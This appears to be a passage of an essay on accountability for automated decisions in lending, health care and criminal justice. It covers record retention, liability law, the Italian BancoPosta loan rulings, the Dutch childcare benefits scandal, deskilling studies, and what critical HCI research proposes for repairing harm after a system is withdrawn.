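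Regulation B does not expressly require lenders to keep the model version or the cut-off score. If a computer makes the decision using only the data entered into it, the official commentary allows the lender to keep just that data. This made sense for a fixed scorecard that the bank could still consult later. If the bank replaces its model every year, the stored data may not be enough to reproduce the score.

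In medicine, much of the law on monitoring software predates the AI Act and is in force. Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, manufacturers must monitor their devices after sale and usually report serious incidents within 15 days. In the United States, manufacturers have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that a device may have caused or contributed to, and hospitals must also report deaths. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also approve a manufacturer's plan for changing an AI model, which sets out the changes and how the manufacturer will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without seeking new approval for each one.

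Incident reports depend on somebody noticing that something went wrong. When a self-fulfilling prediction leads a hospital to withhold radiotherapy, the patient's death looks like a correct forecast, so no single case would give a doctor a reason to file a report.

Software that predicts when an insurer can stop paying for nursing care may not be subject to medical monitoring at all. US law excludes several kinds of administrative software from the definition of a medical device, including software that uses past claims to predict how much care people will use. The family of the 84-year-old patient can complain to the insurer or to Medicare, but the supplier probably has no duty to tell the FDA about a fall at home.

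### Records that disappear too early

An applicant in the United States generally has five years to sue over a violation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. If a bank refuses a plasterer a business loan in January 2027, it may destroy the records in January 2028, but the plasterer can sue until January 2032. This leaves a gap of four years in which the evidence may be gone. For a consumer applicant, the gap is 35 months.

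Criminal cases can last much longer. In Wisconsin, once the deadline for an ordinary appeal has passed, a prisoner can ask the court at any time to set aside a sentence on constitutional grounds. If the defendant awaiting trial for theft goes to prison there and the risk score contributed to the sentence, a court may need the questionnaire and the scoring formula decades later.

Records sometimes remain available long after the deadline for challenging a decision. Medicare Advantage insurers must keep records for ten years, but a patient in a nursing facility has about a day to request a fast appeal. The records will be useful in a lawsuit or a government audit, but they are of little use to a family that did not know what to ask for before the appeal deadline.

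A sensible minimum retention period would be the time allowed for a claim, plus a few months for the court papers to arrive. Storage is a weak reason for a shorter period. If the six records for one loan take up 10 kilobytes, records for a million loans would take up about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Keeping an old model working is harder because it may depend on software that nobody maintains, but the bank needs only one copy of each model.

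Privacy is a better reason for deleting records. The GDPR forbids organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form longer than they need it, and people can often demand that it be erased. A store of old loan applications could leak, or a bank could use it for something the applicants never expected, as hospital researchers did with overdose scores.

The GDPR makes exceptions to the right to erasure when the law requires an organisation to keep the data, or when somebody needs it for a legal claim. These exceptions allow a bank to move decision records to a restricted archive, log who opens them and delete them once the deadline for claims has passed, but they do not justify keeping every application for ever.

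If the plasterer has the stranger's missed payments erased everywhere, the best evidence that those records caused the refusal may be lost, so it would be safer to get a copy first. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, the plasterer could also ask an organisation that no longer needs the data to keep it only for a legal claim.

### Too many people to blame, or only one

Even perfect records may not settle who is responsible. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four obstacles to accountability. One is "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that nobody seems to have caused the harm. People also treat software bugs as inevitable and therefore nobody's fault. They blame the computer, as when a loan officer tells an applicant that "the system" refused. Finally, software companies claim ownership of their products while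 disclaiming liability for them in licence terms.

Nissenbaum's main example was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The software contained errors, and the manufacturer had removed safety hardware used in earlier models and had not tested the machine adequately. Each person involved could point to something that somebody else should have caught.

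Blame can also fall on one person who had little control. Elish (2019) calls this person a "moral crumple zone". The human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish examined the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Accounts of both accidents concentrated on the operators' errors, although the automated systems had left them with confusing information or little practice at taking over.

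These are case studies of accidents, so they do not show how often people unfairly blame the operator, or whether this happens in lending. But a loan officer who has a few minutes per application and needs a manager's permission to override the score is in a similar position. If a refusal turns out to be wrong, the bank can say that a trained employee checked it. Blaming either the computer or the loan officer draws attention away from the managers who set the cut-off score and the officer's workload.

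The person who approves a decision may still deserve some blame. A doctor who signs a denial of care without opening the patient's notes has done something wrong, whatever the software predicted. To judge the doctor fairly, a reviewer needs to know what the doctor could see, how long they spent on the case, and what happened to colleagues who disagreed with the software. An entry that reads only "reviewed by physician" makes the doctor responsible without showing whether they had a real chance to decide.

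### A refused loan at the post office

When suppliers and deployers are separate companies, even an investigator with the power to inspect them, which customers lack, can take months to establish who did what. In a decision of 3 July 2026, Italy's data protection authority (Garante Privacy, 2026) describes its inquiry into how Experian Italia processed data for CGS-X, a service provided by another company, Major 1. Its inspectors visited Experian, Major 1, the information company Cerved and the utility company Hera between March and June 2024, and carried out more on-site checks in October because the inquiry was so complex.

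On 7 October 2026 the same authority issued two decisions about one refused loan. An employee of Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company, had applied for a BancoPosta loan, which post offices offer but Deutsche Bank provides. According to Rijo (2026), in *Italy fines Poste Italiane €48,000 over BancoPosta loan privacy notice*, she complained that when the bank refused the loan, it entered her net income and existing financial commitments in a shared platform. Colleagues who handled loan applications could see the entry, as could anyone using one post office director's workstation.

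Contracts between Poste Italiane and Deutsche Bank described each as the other's "processor", which under the GDPR means an organisation that handles data on another's behalf. Italy's data protection authority found that both were in fact controllers, which decide for themselves why and how to use data. According to the authority's official summary, quoted in Help Consumatori's *Prestiti BancoPosta, il Garante Privacy sanziona Poste Italiane*, Poste collected loan applications and chose a suitable product for each customer. Deutsche Bank then assessed the applicant's creditworthiness and made the final decision.

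The authority fined Poste €48,000 and Deutsche Bank €33,000 because their privacy notices did not properly explain who received applicants' data. Poste had argued that a short notice avoided "privacy fatigue", but the authority replied that brevity does not justify leaving out essential information. It gave the bank six months to correct its notice.

The employee first complained only about Deutsche Bank, and Rijo reports that the authority's staff asked whether she wanted to include Poste. Someone outside the company would have known even less about how the two divided the work. Kerry Thornhill, who read both decisions in Italian, reports in Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds* (2026) that, according to the bank, applicants receive only the final result, through Poste, and see nothing of the credit assessment. An applicant who knows only about Poste will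 therefore ask Poste for reasons, even though it did not make the decision.

The rulings are about privacy notices. Thornhill points out that the authority did not find that software had made the decision, or consider whether the employee had received adequate reasons. The companies mentioned a "pre-scoring" stage and a score based on Poste's account data, but the authority only recorded what they said. The rulings are still useful to other refused applicants because they show that companies cannot settle their responsibilities under the GDPR by choosing convenient labels for each other in a contract.

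The case also shows how long records may have to last. The employee complained in January 2024, and the decisions came 33 months later. A log kept only for the AI Act's minimum of six months would have been deleted by then. During the investigation, both companies deleted the employee's data at her request. Her colleagues could then no longer see her income, but the deletion could make it harder for her to challenge the refusal.

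### Suing over defective software

Nissenbaum's proposed remedies included strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm from a defective product even if nobody can prove carelessness. This helps with the problem of many hands because the injured person does not have to find the engineer who made the mistake. The EU has had strict liability for products since 1985, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly covers software, which includes AI systems. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market or enter service after that date.

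The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but the directive makes this easier. Once the claimant shows with facts and evidence that the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes this if the product had an obvious malfunction in ordinary use or broke safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage.

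A further presumption is designed for complicated products. A claimant who faces excessive difficulty proving the defect or the causal link, even after disclosure, need only show that the disputed element is likely. The defendant can then try to rebut the presumption. Suppose a hospital in the EU withholds radiotherapy because a new model underestimates how well some tumours respond. The patient's family might be unable to trace the error through the model, but could use the supplier's test results to show that a defect was likely.

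The family could still have trouble getting the records. The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the defendant has, so a supplier that lawfully deleted its logs after six months may face no presumption for failing to produce them. The hospital may have the logs instead, but these disclosure rules apply to it only if it is also a defendant under the directive. If several companies are liable for the same damage, though, the family can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves.

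Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A later substantial modification starts a new period. This could matter for a medical model that the supplier keeps retraining, since some updates may be substantial modifications.

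The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used even partly for professional purposes. Financial losses count if they result from one of these kinds of damage, so an injured patient can claim lost wages.

The directive does not cover a refused loan. The plasterer has lost work and income but was not injured, and no property or data was damaged. The directive's introductory text confirms that purely economic loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not create liability on their own. The directive also does not cover time in jail because of a faulty risk score. A patient who fell after going home too early would have an injury, but would have to show that the prediction of a seventeen-day stay was a safety defect in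 the product and that it caused the fall.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped more people bring fault-based claims for harm involving AI systems. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. National law would still have decided which losses qualified for compensation, but these could have included losses from discrimination by a lender's software. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it that October.

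A European applicant can claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR for financial and other losses caused by a breach of the regulation. If a credit bureau and a bank are both responsible for damage from the same processing, either can be made to pay the full compensation and then recover the other's share. A plasterer whose file contained a stranger's missed payments could claim if the bureau had breached the GDPR and records from the time showed that those payments caused the refusal. If the file was accurate but the model underestimated how likely self-employed people are to repay, there may have been no breach.

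## What remains after a system is withdrawn

If the bank discovers that its model underestimates self-employed people and stops using it, the next tradesperson to apply may get a fairer answer, but the plasterer still has no van, and the refusal is still on file. Loan officers who watched the model turn down tradespeople for years may keep doubting them. Upol Ehsan and colleagues named such lasting effects in *The Algorithmic Imprint* (2022), a paper about exam grades.

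### Exam grades in Bangladesh

A-levels are British exams that pupils take at the end of secondary school. When the pandemic prevented the summer 2020 exams, schools sent the exam boards a predicted grade for each pupil and a ranking of the pupils in each subject. In England, an algorithm designed by the exam regulator, Ofqual, then adjusted these predictions using the school's past results. A school's best chemistry student was therefore unlikely to get the top grade if nobody there had received it in the previous three years. According to Ofqual's figures, the algorithm lowered about 39% of A-level grades and raised about 2%.

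*Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a paper on algorithmic bias, accepts that a school's record is a reasonable check on its teachers' predictions. It objects to how closely the model tied individual grades to that record, because a grade is supposed to reflect one pupil's achievement.

After protests in several countries, the boards went back to the teachers' predictions. *Teaching Resources for Embedding Ethics in Mathematics* (2023) concludes that the algorithm had no impact on the grades pupils eventually received. That is nearly right for England, where pupils kept the algorithm's grade only if it was higher than their teacher's. But pupils received the algorithm's grades on 13 August, and the government didn't withdraw them until 17 August. Some popular university courses filled up between those dates, so a pupil whose grade was then raised could still have to wait until the following year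 for a place.

Ehsan and colleagues worked with people in Bangladesh for more than a year, conducted 47 interviews and compiled a timeline of events. They argue that the algorithm left an imprint on infrastructure, social life and individuals, and that removing it did not undo this. The replacement grades, for instance, were the predictions that schools had made as input for the algorithm. A candidate who had studied with private tutors might have no school to predict a grade.

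Interviews are a good way to discover such effects, but they cannot show how common the effects were. The algorithm's effects are also hard to separate from those of the cancelled exams, because pupils would still have had grades for exams they never sat if the boards had used teachers' predictions from the start.

### Decisions that nobody reopens

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, examined 40 campaigns against particular systems, including tools for hiring, health care, welfare and policing. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems. The researchers built a timeline of each campaign from news reports, court papers and other public documents, and sorted the events into six phases:

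- discovery, when people learn that the system exists or does harm
- diagnosis, when critics gather evidence
- dissemination, when they take their concerns to a wider audience
- dialogue between the critics and the system's owner
- a decision to repair the system, abandon it or change nothing
- death, which covers what happens after the owner abandons it

Campaigns often moved back and forth between these phases, and some skipped one or more. Campaigns against consumer products succeeded faster than those against systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them.

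Most organisations that abandoned a system already in use left its past decisions standing. As far as Johnson and colleagues could tell, employers did not look again at CVs that software had rejected, and Oregon did not reopen closed child welfare investigations after dropping a screening tool. The exam boards were an exception, as was Idaho, where a legal settlement guaranteed that people whose home-care budgets an algorithm had cut would keep their original budgets. The lawyers spent about 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 in expert fees to get that result.

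Few organisations paid compensation, and those that did sometimes left out people with similar losses. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care it had cut using an algorithm, but nothing to hundreds of others. The state bore the whole cost, although another organisation, interRAI, had developed the algorithm.

A supplier can also keep selling a system that one customer has dropped. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, software for predicting crime, the company that made it renamed itself Geolitica. SoundThinking acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property in 2023 and still maintains versions of the software. Similarly, a defendant whose local court abandons a risk score might encounter it again in the next county.

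Johnson and colleagues do not say exactly how many organisations left old decisions alone. They chose cases with plenty of public documentation, so their sample might miss both banks that quietly reviewed past refusals and banks that quietly replaced their model without reviewing anything. Skipping the review is cheaper and probably more common.

### Six kinds of debris

Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, divides what remains after a withdrawal into six types. The examples in the table apply them to the bank.

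| Type of debris | What remains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | General distrust of the organisation | Tradespeople stop applying to the bank |
| Accountability | Harm that nobody is responsible for putting right | The bank and the credit bureau send the plasterer back and forth |
| Capability | Lost human skill | Loan officers can no longer assess a business's accounts |
| Data | Records the system produced | The old score is still in the customer database |
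| Procedural | Routines built around the system | Staff still send every self-employed applicant for extra checks |
| Equity | Unrepaired harm to particular people | The plasterer has no van |

The types are useful for finding problems that a technical shutdown would miss, but the paper is conceptual, and Frimpong measured none of them. One of its two cases is a recruiting tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017. The tool had learned from the CVs of mostly male recruits and marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Recruiters looked at its recommendations, but nobody has published evidence of how they chose candidates afterwards. Frimpong acknowledges that any lasting influence on Amazon's recruitment is an inference.

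Frimpong also proposes a checklist for withdrawing a system, with steps numbered 0 to 12. The organisation first records why it is withdrawing the system, then preserves its outputs and a timeline of the actions that followed from them. It compares what the system was meant to do with what staff used it for, and reviews failures and near misses. Next it checks for damage to its data, its routines, its employees' skills and the people affected. It then gives those people a way to appeal or seek compensation, names an officer responsible for the remaining risks, makes corrections, informs the public and records the lessons. Each step lists evidence that an auditor could inspect, such as the written procedures from before and after the withdrawal.

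An organisation that followed this checklist voluntarily would be collecting evidence against itself. Frimpong recognises this and expects the checklist to work only if regulators or large customers require it and the law gives some protection to organisations that report their failures honestly. Aviation has such protection for people who report incidents. But the protection should not keep the records out of the plasterer's compensation claim.

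### Repeating a system's mistakes

People may keep making a system's mistakes after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked volunteers to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. Some volunteers also saw a recommendation for each picture, supposedly from an AI system. The recommendations were right for 50 of the 60 pictures and wrong for the ten with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

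In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who saw the recommendations misclassified an average of 2.2 of these ten pictures, compared with 0.7 for those who worked alone. The second experiment, with 199 online volunteers, added a later phase in which nobody had any help. People who had seen the recommendations got 35% of the critical pictures wrong with the system and 18% wrong without it. Those who had never seen them got 5% wrong in the later phase. Five more pictures had equal numbers of dark and light cells, and so had no right answer. On these, people who had used the system gave the answer that matched its bias an average of 2.9 times out of five, compared with 2.2 for the others.

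In the third experiment, with 197 participants, the error rate fell only from 37% to 33% after the system was withdrawn. Half of the participants first practised without the system and got 7% of the critical pictures wrong, but their error rate also rose to 37% once they saw its recommendations. About four in five participants noticed that the system made mistakes.

The volunteers were not doctors, and the unaided phase came straight after the aided one, so the experiments do not show whether the effect lasts for weeks or occurs in hospitals. If it does, the insurer's care coordinators might still consider seventeen days a normal stay for a broken hip after the insurer stopped using its software.

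In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) told some of their 198 volunteers before the task that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. After the system was withdrawn, the warned volunteers misclassified about 14% of the critical pictures, compared with about 28% for the others. But the warning made no clear difference to how volunteers classified pictures with no right answer. In a further experiment, warned volunteers who had used the system still made more errors than people who worked alone throughout. A warning seems worth giving because it costs almost nothing, but an organisation that withdraws a biased system should also check its employees' later decisions.

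### Colonoscopies without AI

Doctors may also lose skill by relying on a system that works well. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who used a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspicious areas on the screen, and switched it on or off according to the date.

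The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 11). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations in which they used the software. A hospital that compared days with and without the software would see an improvement of about three percentage points, although both rates were below the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may therefore have exaggerated the software's benefit. However, after adjustment, the difference between the original rate and the rate with the software could be due to chance.

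The researchers did not assign doctors to the software at random, so something else may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the software arrived, from 795 to 1,382 (Science Media Centre, 2025). Tired or hurried doctors might miss more adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. These patients may have differed from earlier ones in ways the adjustment missed. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls, as one would expect if their rates in those three months had been unusually high by chance.

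In a letter also called *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may turn to other tasks when software takes over part of their work. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is missing or wrong, for example by scheduling regular practice without it. In a reply printed with the letter, the Polish team described its own study as a way of generating hypotheses.

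A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before that period, 26.7% during it and 27.2% after it. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% afterwards, but that remaining gain largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each examination.

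Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may fade once the software is gone. This is plausible, but the Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a loss. For experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall in the detection rate from 28% to about 23%. A hospital that withdraws such software should therefore monitor detection rates for a while, but it has no good reason to assume that its doctors have permanently lost their skill.

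### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government has spent years trying to repair the harm from a system it withdrew. Parents there receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority can later demand it back. According to Frimpong, the authority used a self-learning risk model from 2013 to 2019 to identify applications that might be fraudulent. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model gave each application a score, and that an official checked the highest-scoring ones without being told why they had scored so high. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

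The penalties came from legal interpretation and officials' decisions, not from the model. Until 2019, the tax authority and the country's highest administrative court read the law as all or nothing. For example, a parent who had received €12,000 in a year but could not prove payment of a small part of their own contribution might have to return the full €12,000. Officials could also label a parent's mistake as intentional or grossly negligent, which ruled out an affordable repayment plan. In some cases, officials who suspected a childminding agency stopped payments to hundreds of its customers before establishing whether any particular parent had done wrong.

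The model helped officials choose which families to examine, and it made them more likely to choose people without Dutch nationality. The law and the officials turned small errors into ruinous debts. Even a model that perfectly identified parents with incomplete paperwork would have led to the same demands for repayment, so removing the model without changing the rules would have left much of the harm in place.

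Frimpong reports that the authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud and that many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Some went bankrupt. Youth-protection services removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, which Frimpong attributes to the financial and administrative consequences. That link is less certain, because in 2022 Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar ones and found no sign that the scandal had increased the use of child protection measures. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

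A month earlier, the government had promised at least €30,000 to each recognised victim. Parents with larger losses could ask for an individual assessment and further compensation, and the government also cancelled or paid off many of their debts. Parents qualify if the tax authority treated them unfairly or too harshly, whether or not the model selected them, so they do not have to prove what the model did. Johnson and colleagues are therefore inaccurate in describing the €30,000 as a payment to families whom an algorithm had falsely accused.

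In 2021, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received a payment. Nearly 70,000 parents had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, compared with an early estimate of 26,000 families. By 2025, the government had recognised more than 40,000 of the applicants as victims, but many were still waiting for a decision on their full losses over four years after the original promise.

A fixed payment can arrive quickly because it requires little evidence, but €30,000 is generous for someone who lost €2,000 and far too little for someone who lost a house. An individual assessment can be fairer, but caseworkers have to reconstruct decisions that may be ten years old. Combining the two was sensible, but the fixed payment attracted many applicants, and each of them could then join the queue for an individual assessment.

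### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission has sometimes required companies to delete models as well as the data behind them. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models built from users' photos without proper consent. Such an order prevents a company from profiting from data it should not have used and makes it harder to bring the same model back under another name.

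The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters among its customers, who had not chosen to use the software. The FTC alleged that false matches led employees to follow, search or publicly accuse innocent people, including an 11-year-old girl whom they stopped and searched. A 2023 settlement with the FTC banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The company also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and tell outside companies to do the same.

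These terms protect future shoppers, but deleting an image does nothing for a girl whom employees have already searched. If a regulator made the bank delete its lending model, the plasterer would still have been refused, and other companies might still hold copies of the score. Deletion could even make it harder to correct past mistakes, because the bank could no longer rerun old applications to find out whom the model had wrongly refused. A regulator could avoid this by having an independent body keep a sealed copy of the model until the old cases are settled.

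### What a full repair would require

If the bank withdrew its model because it underestimated self-employed people, a full repair would require it to:

1. Preserve the model, the cut-offs, the applications and the results until it has settled all the old cases.
2. Search its records for everyone the fault might have affected. Waiting for complaints would miss most of them, as the low rate of appeals in Medicare Advantage suggests.
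3. Decide those applications again with a corrected model, have an employee review the close cases, and tell each applicant what went wrong.
4. Correct its own records, inform every organisation that received the faulty information, and ask them to reconsider any decision based on it.
5. Offer the loan on the original terms to people who still want it and can afford it, and compensate them for losses caused by the delay. A modest fixed payment could come first, followed by an individual assessment with a firm deadline.
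6. Keep the old model's decisions from distorting the next one, remove routines built around it, and check whether loan officers still refuse too many tradespeople.
7. Put a named manager in charge, and let an outside body check how many people the bank found, contacted and compensated.

Rerunning the applications would cost little if the bank had kept its records. Compensation would cost far more, so the bank has a reason not to look for people who do not know they have a claim. A regulator would therefore probably have to order the search.

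Harm is harder to repair in medicine and law, where no payment can undo a patient's fall or give a defendant back months in jail. Organisations should therefore start with the decisions that are still causing harm, such as a care payment that has just stopped or a sentence someone is still serving.

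## What critical human-computer interaction research proposes

Researchers in critical human-computer interaction (HCI) study who has the power to choose and shape decision systems. A bank, for example, can compensate everyone its old model wrongly refused and still choose the next model without consulting any of them. Much HCI research aims to make software easier to use, which for a lending system means easier for the loan officer. Critical researchers also ask whom the software affects, who decides how it works and whether the organisation should have it. Eiband and colleagues associate this outlook with work on accountability, which often considers a system's legal and ethical setting as well as its use.

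Suppose a redesigned screen lets an insurer's employee predict the length of a patient's stay in two minutes instead of ten. An ordinary usability test would count this as a success, but it would not include the patient, who doesn't use the screen.

### Why the plasterer cannot read the score

In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, which Virginia Tech's *Reading Group Summary* (2019) outlines. A company or government may keep its method secret. Most people lack the training to read code. And a learned model may combine its inputs in ways that do not correspond to human reasoning, so even an expert with full access cannot follow how it reaches a result.

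Each source of opacity needs a different remedy. A court order to hand over the credit bureau's code would end the secrecy, but the plasterer would still have to find a programmer who can read it. The programmer may read every line and still be unable to explain why the score is 580, because the model weighs 400 inputs in combination. The bureau would then have to use a simpler model, or let the programmer test how the score responds to changes in the plasterer's file.

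Burrell's distinction helps in choosing a remedy, but opacity may not be the plasterer's main problem. If the plasterer's file lists a stranger's missed payments, even a simple formula published in full could produce the same wrong refusal.

### Seeing a system without being able to change it

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, list ten reasons to doubt an assumption behind many calls for transparency, that people who can observe a system will understand it and so be able to govern it. For example, an organisation can hide an important document among hundreds of reams of paper. A disclosed model goes out of date if the organisation keeps changing it, and even its engineers may be unable to explain what it does. Publicity also has little effect on some companies, such as data brokers, which trade in personal information. Ananny and Crawford also object that transparency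 leaves individuals to find, interpret and act on the information themselves.

If the insurer gave the 84-year-old patient's family the complete model on Tuesday afternoon, and the deadline for a fast appeal were noon on Wednesday, the family could hardly open the files in time. Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system, at how people, software and rules work together, instead of only inside the software. Here that would include the date a care coordinator sets for a review, the time a physician has for each case, and the rule about who pays during an appeal. Making the insurer pay until the independent reviewer decides would help the family far more than access to the model.

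The argument is weaker when someone who sees the information has the power to act on it. In the nH Predict lawsuit, the patients need the insurer's documents because a court can act on them. Ananny and Crawford accept that holding a system accountable may require access to its code, so an insurer cannot fairly cite their work to justify secrecy. *Transparent to whom* (2018) argues that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. A patient's family would be such an audience, but it would still need a forum that can order the insurer to pay.

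### A missed hearing with a good reason

Written rules never cover every case, so the people who apply them have to fill the gaps. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called such people street-level bureaucrats; they include police officers, teachers and judges. In *Street–Level Algorithms*, Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019) compare these bureaucrats with software that makes similar decisions. They argue that a bureaucrat can reconsider the rule before deciding an unfamiliar case, whereas an algorithm applies the rule it has learned and can change only after the decision, if somebody corrects it.

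Mothers protested in 2008 when Facebook acted against photographs of them breastfeeding. The company made an exception, and its moderators had to decide whether it covered photographs in which the baby was not feeding. Software trained to detect nudity would have classified the same photographs based on its training examples, possibly with high confidence.

Suppose a defendant awaiting trial for theft missed a hearing last year because of emergency surgery. A judge can recognize that the rule about missed hearings is meant to identify people who avoid court, and disregard this one. The risk score counts it like any other missed hearing. The developers might add an exception later, but that would not help this defendant. If the judge follows the score and orders detention, the mistake will not be visible in the court's data, so the developers may never see a reason to add the exception.

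Alkhatib and Bernstein point out that more data may not help with rare combinations of circumstances. If a combination occurs in one defendant in 100,000, a court with 10,000 past cases can expect 0.1 examples of it. Ten times as many cases would bring the expected number to one.

Officials can reconsider a rule, but Alkhatib and Bernstein acknowledge that they have often used this discretion to discriminate. Pretrial officers in some US courts can override a risk score's recommendation outside the courtroom, where few people can check their reasons. Alkhatib and Bernstein also cite an estimate that software could reduce jailing by 40% without increasing crime. Most defendants could therefore fare better under a fixed score than under a judge, even if an unusual defendant fares worse.

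In 2019, Alkhatib and Bernstein assumed that software could not reflect on a case before deciding it, though they acknowledged that this might change. Language models can now reason about an unfamiliar case before they answer, so the assumption no longer holds for all software. It still holds for a score that adds a fixed number of points for a missed hearing. Even a more capable model would need information about why the defendant missed the hearing, such as having surgery, and a questionnaire that records only the number of missed hearings would leave that out.

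### People who never become users

Designers usually start a project by asking who the users are. In *Post-Userism*, Baumer and Brubaker (2017) argue that this question has helped HCI researchers take people seriously, but that it leaves out people who are affected by a system but don't use it. For example, someone who appears in a photograph on social media must open an account, and so become a user, before they can comment on the photograph or remove their name from it.

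Baumer and Brubaker examine how people appear in a system's data, on its screen, in its design process and in the way researchers talk about technology. The 84-year-old patient appears in the insurer's data as an age, a diagnosis and a living arrangement. But the screen is for the care coordinator, the designers may have interviewed only coordinators, and a researcher who reported that "users" liked the program would also mean coordinators.

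One remedy is to represent people like the patient during design, even if they will never have an account. Another is to design for delegates, who act on someone else's behalf. Some office software already lets an assistant answer a manager's email under the assistant's own name. An insurer could similarly let the patient's daughter see the record and correct "lives with spouse" if the spouse has died.

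Baumer and Brubaker present their approach as a way to frame problems and do not expect it to solve them all. The approach does not give the insurer a reason to act on what its designers learn. In the later *Algorithmic Subjectivities*, Baumer, Taylor and colleagues (2024) ask what kinds of worlds algorithmic systems help to create and what others might be possible. The insurer, for example, could stop predicting lengths of stay and rely on regular assessments of each patient.

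### What families and caseworkers told researchers

Several field studies concern child welfare, where some US agencies use learned systems to help decide which families to investigate. *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020) cites an estimate that 37.4% of US children experience such an investigation by age 18.

Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, held workshops with 83 people, including families involved with child welfare agencies, agency employees and service providers. They found that general distrust of the existing system contributed greatly to people's discomfort with algorithms, and recommended greater transparency and better communication to reduce it.

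Making people comfortable is a doubtful goal if they distrust an agency because it has treated them badly. Better communication might discourage them from challenging wrong decisions, as reassuring explanations of court decisions might. Two of the researchers, Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, had also helped develop a child welfare screening tool for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, so they had some reason to look for ways to make such tools acceptable.

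*Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022) asks whether agencies should use these tools at all. The researchers held seven design workshops with 35 people who had been affected by the child welfare system or worked in it, and explored alternatives that used little or no technology. The paper also mentions an algorithm in St. Paul, Minnesota, meant to identify children at risk of entering the juvenile justice system. Parents and teachers organised and blocked it early, which is much easier than finding and correcting a system's decisions years later.

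*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports a two-year ethnography of one agency. Caseworkers had to collect information about families, enter it into algorithms, and then fix the problems that resulted. Faults in the algorithms also led to inconsistent and unreliable decisions. These findings complicate the contrast between flexible officials and rigid software, because the caseworkers could still use their judgement but the software took up time they needed for it.

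These findings may not apply to lending. Researchers may be able to reach a family under investigation through its caseworker, but someone refused a loan may never hear from the bank again. To find these people, researchers would probably need the bank's list of refused applicants, which the bank has little reason to share.

### Requirements for people affected later

The arguments and field studies suggest several things that organisations could build into a system and the work around it.

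| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Notice to people who do not use the system | The insurer tells the patient and family that software predicted a stay of seventeen days |
| Access for a helper | The patient's daughter can correct the record under her own name |
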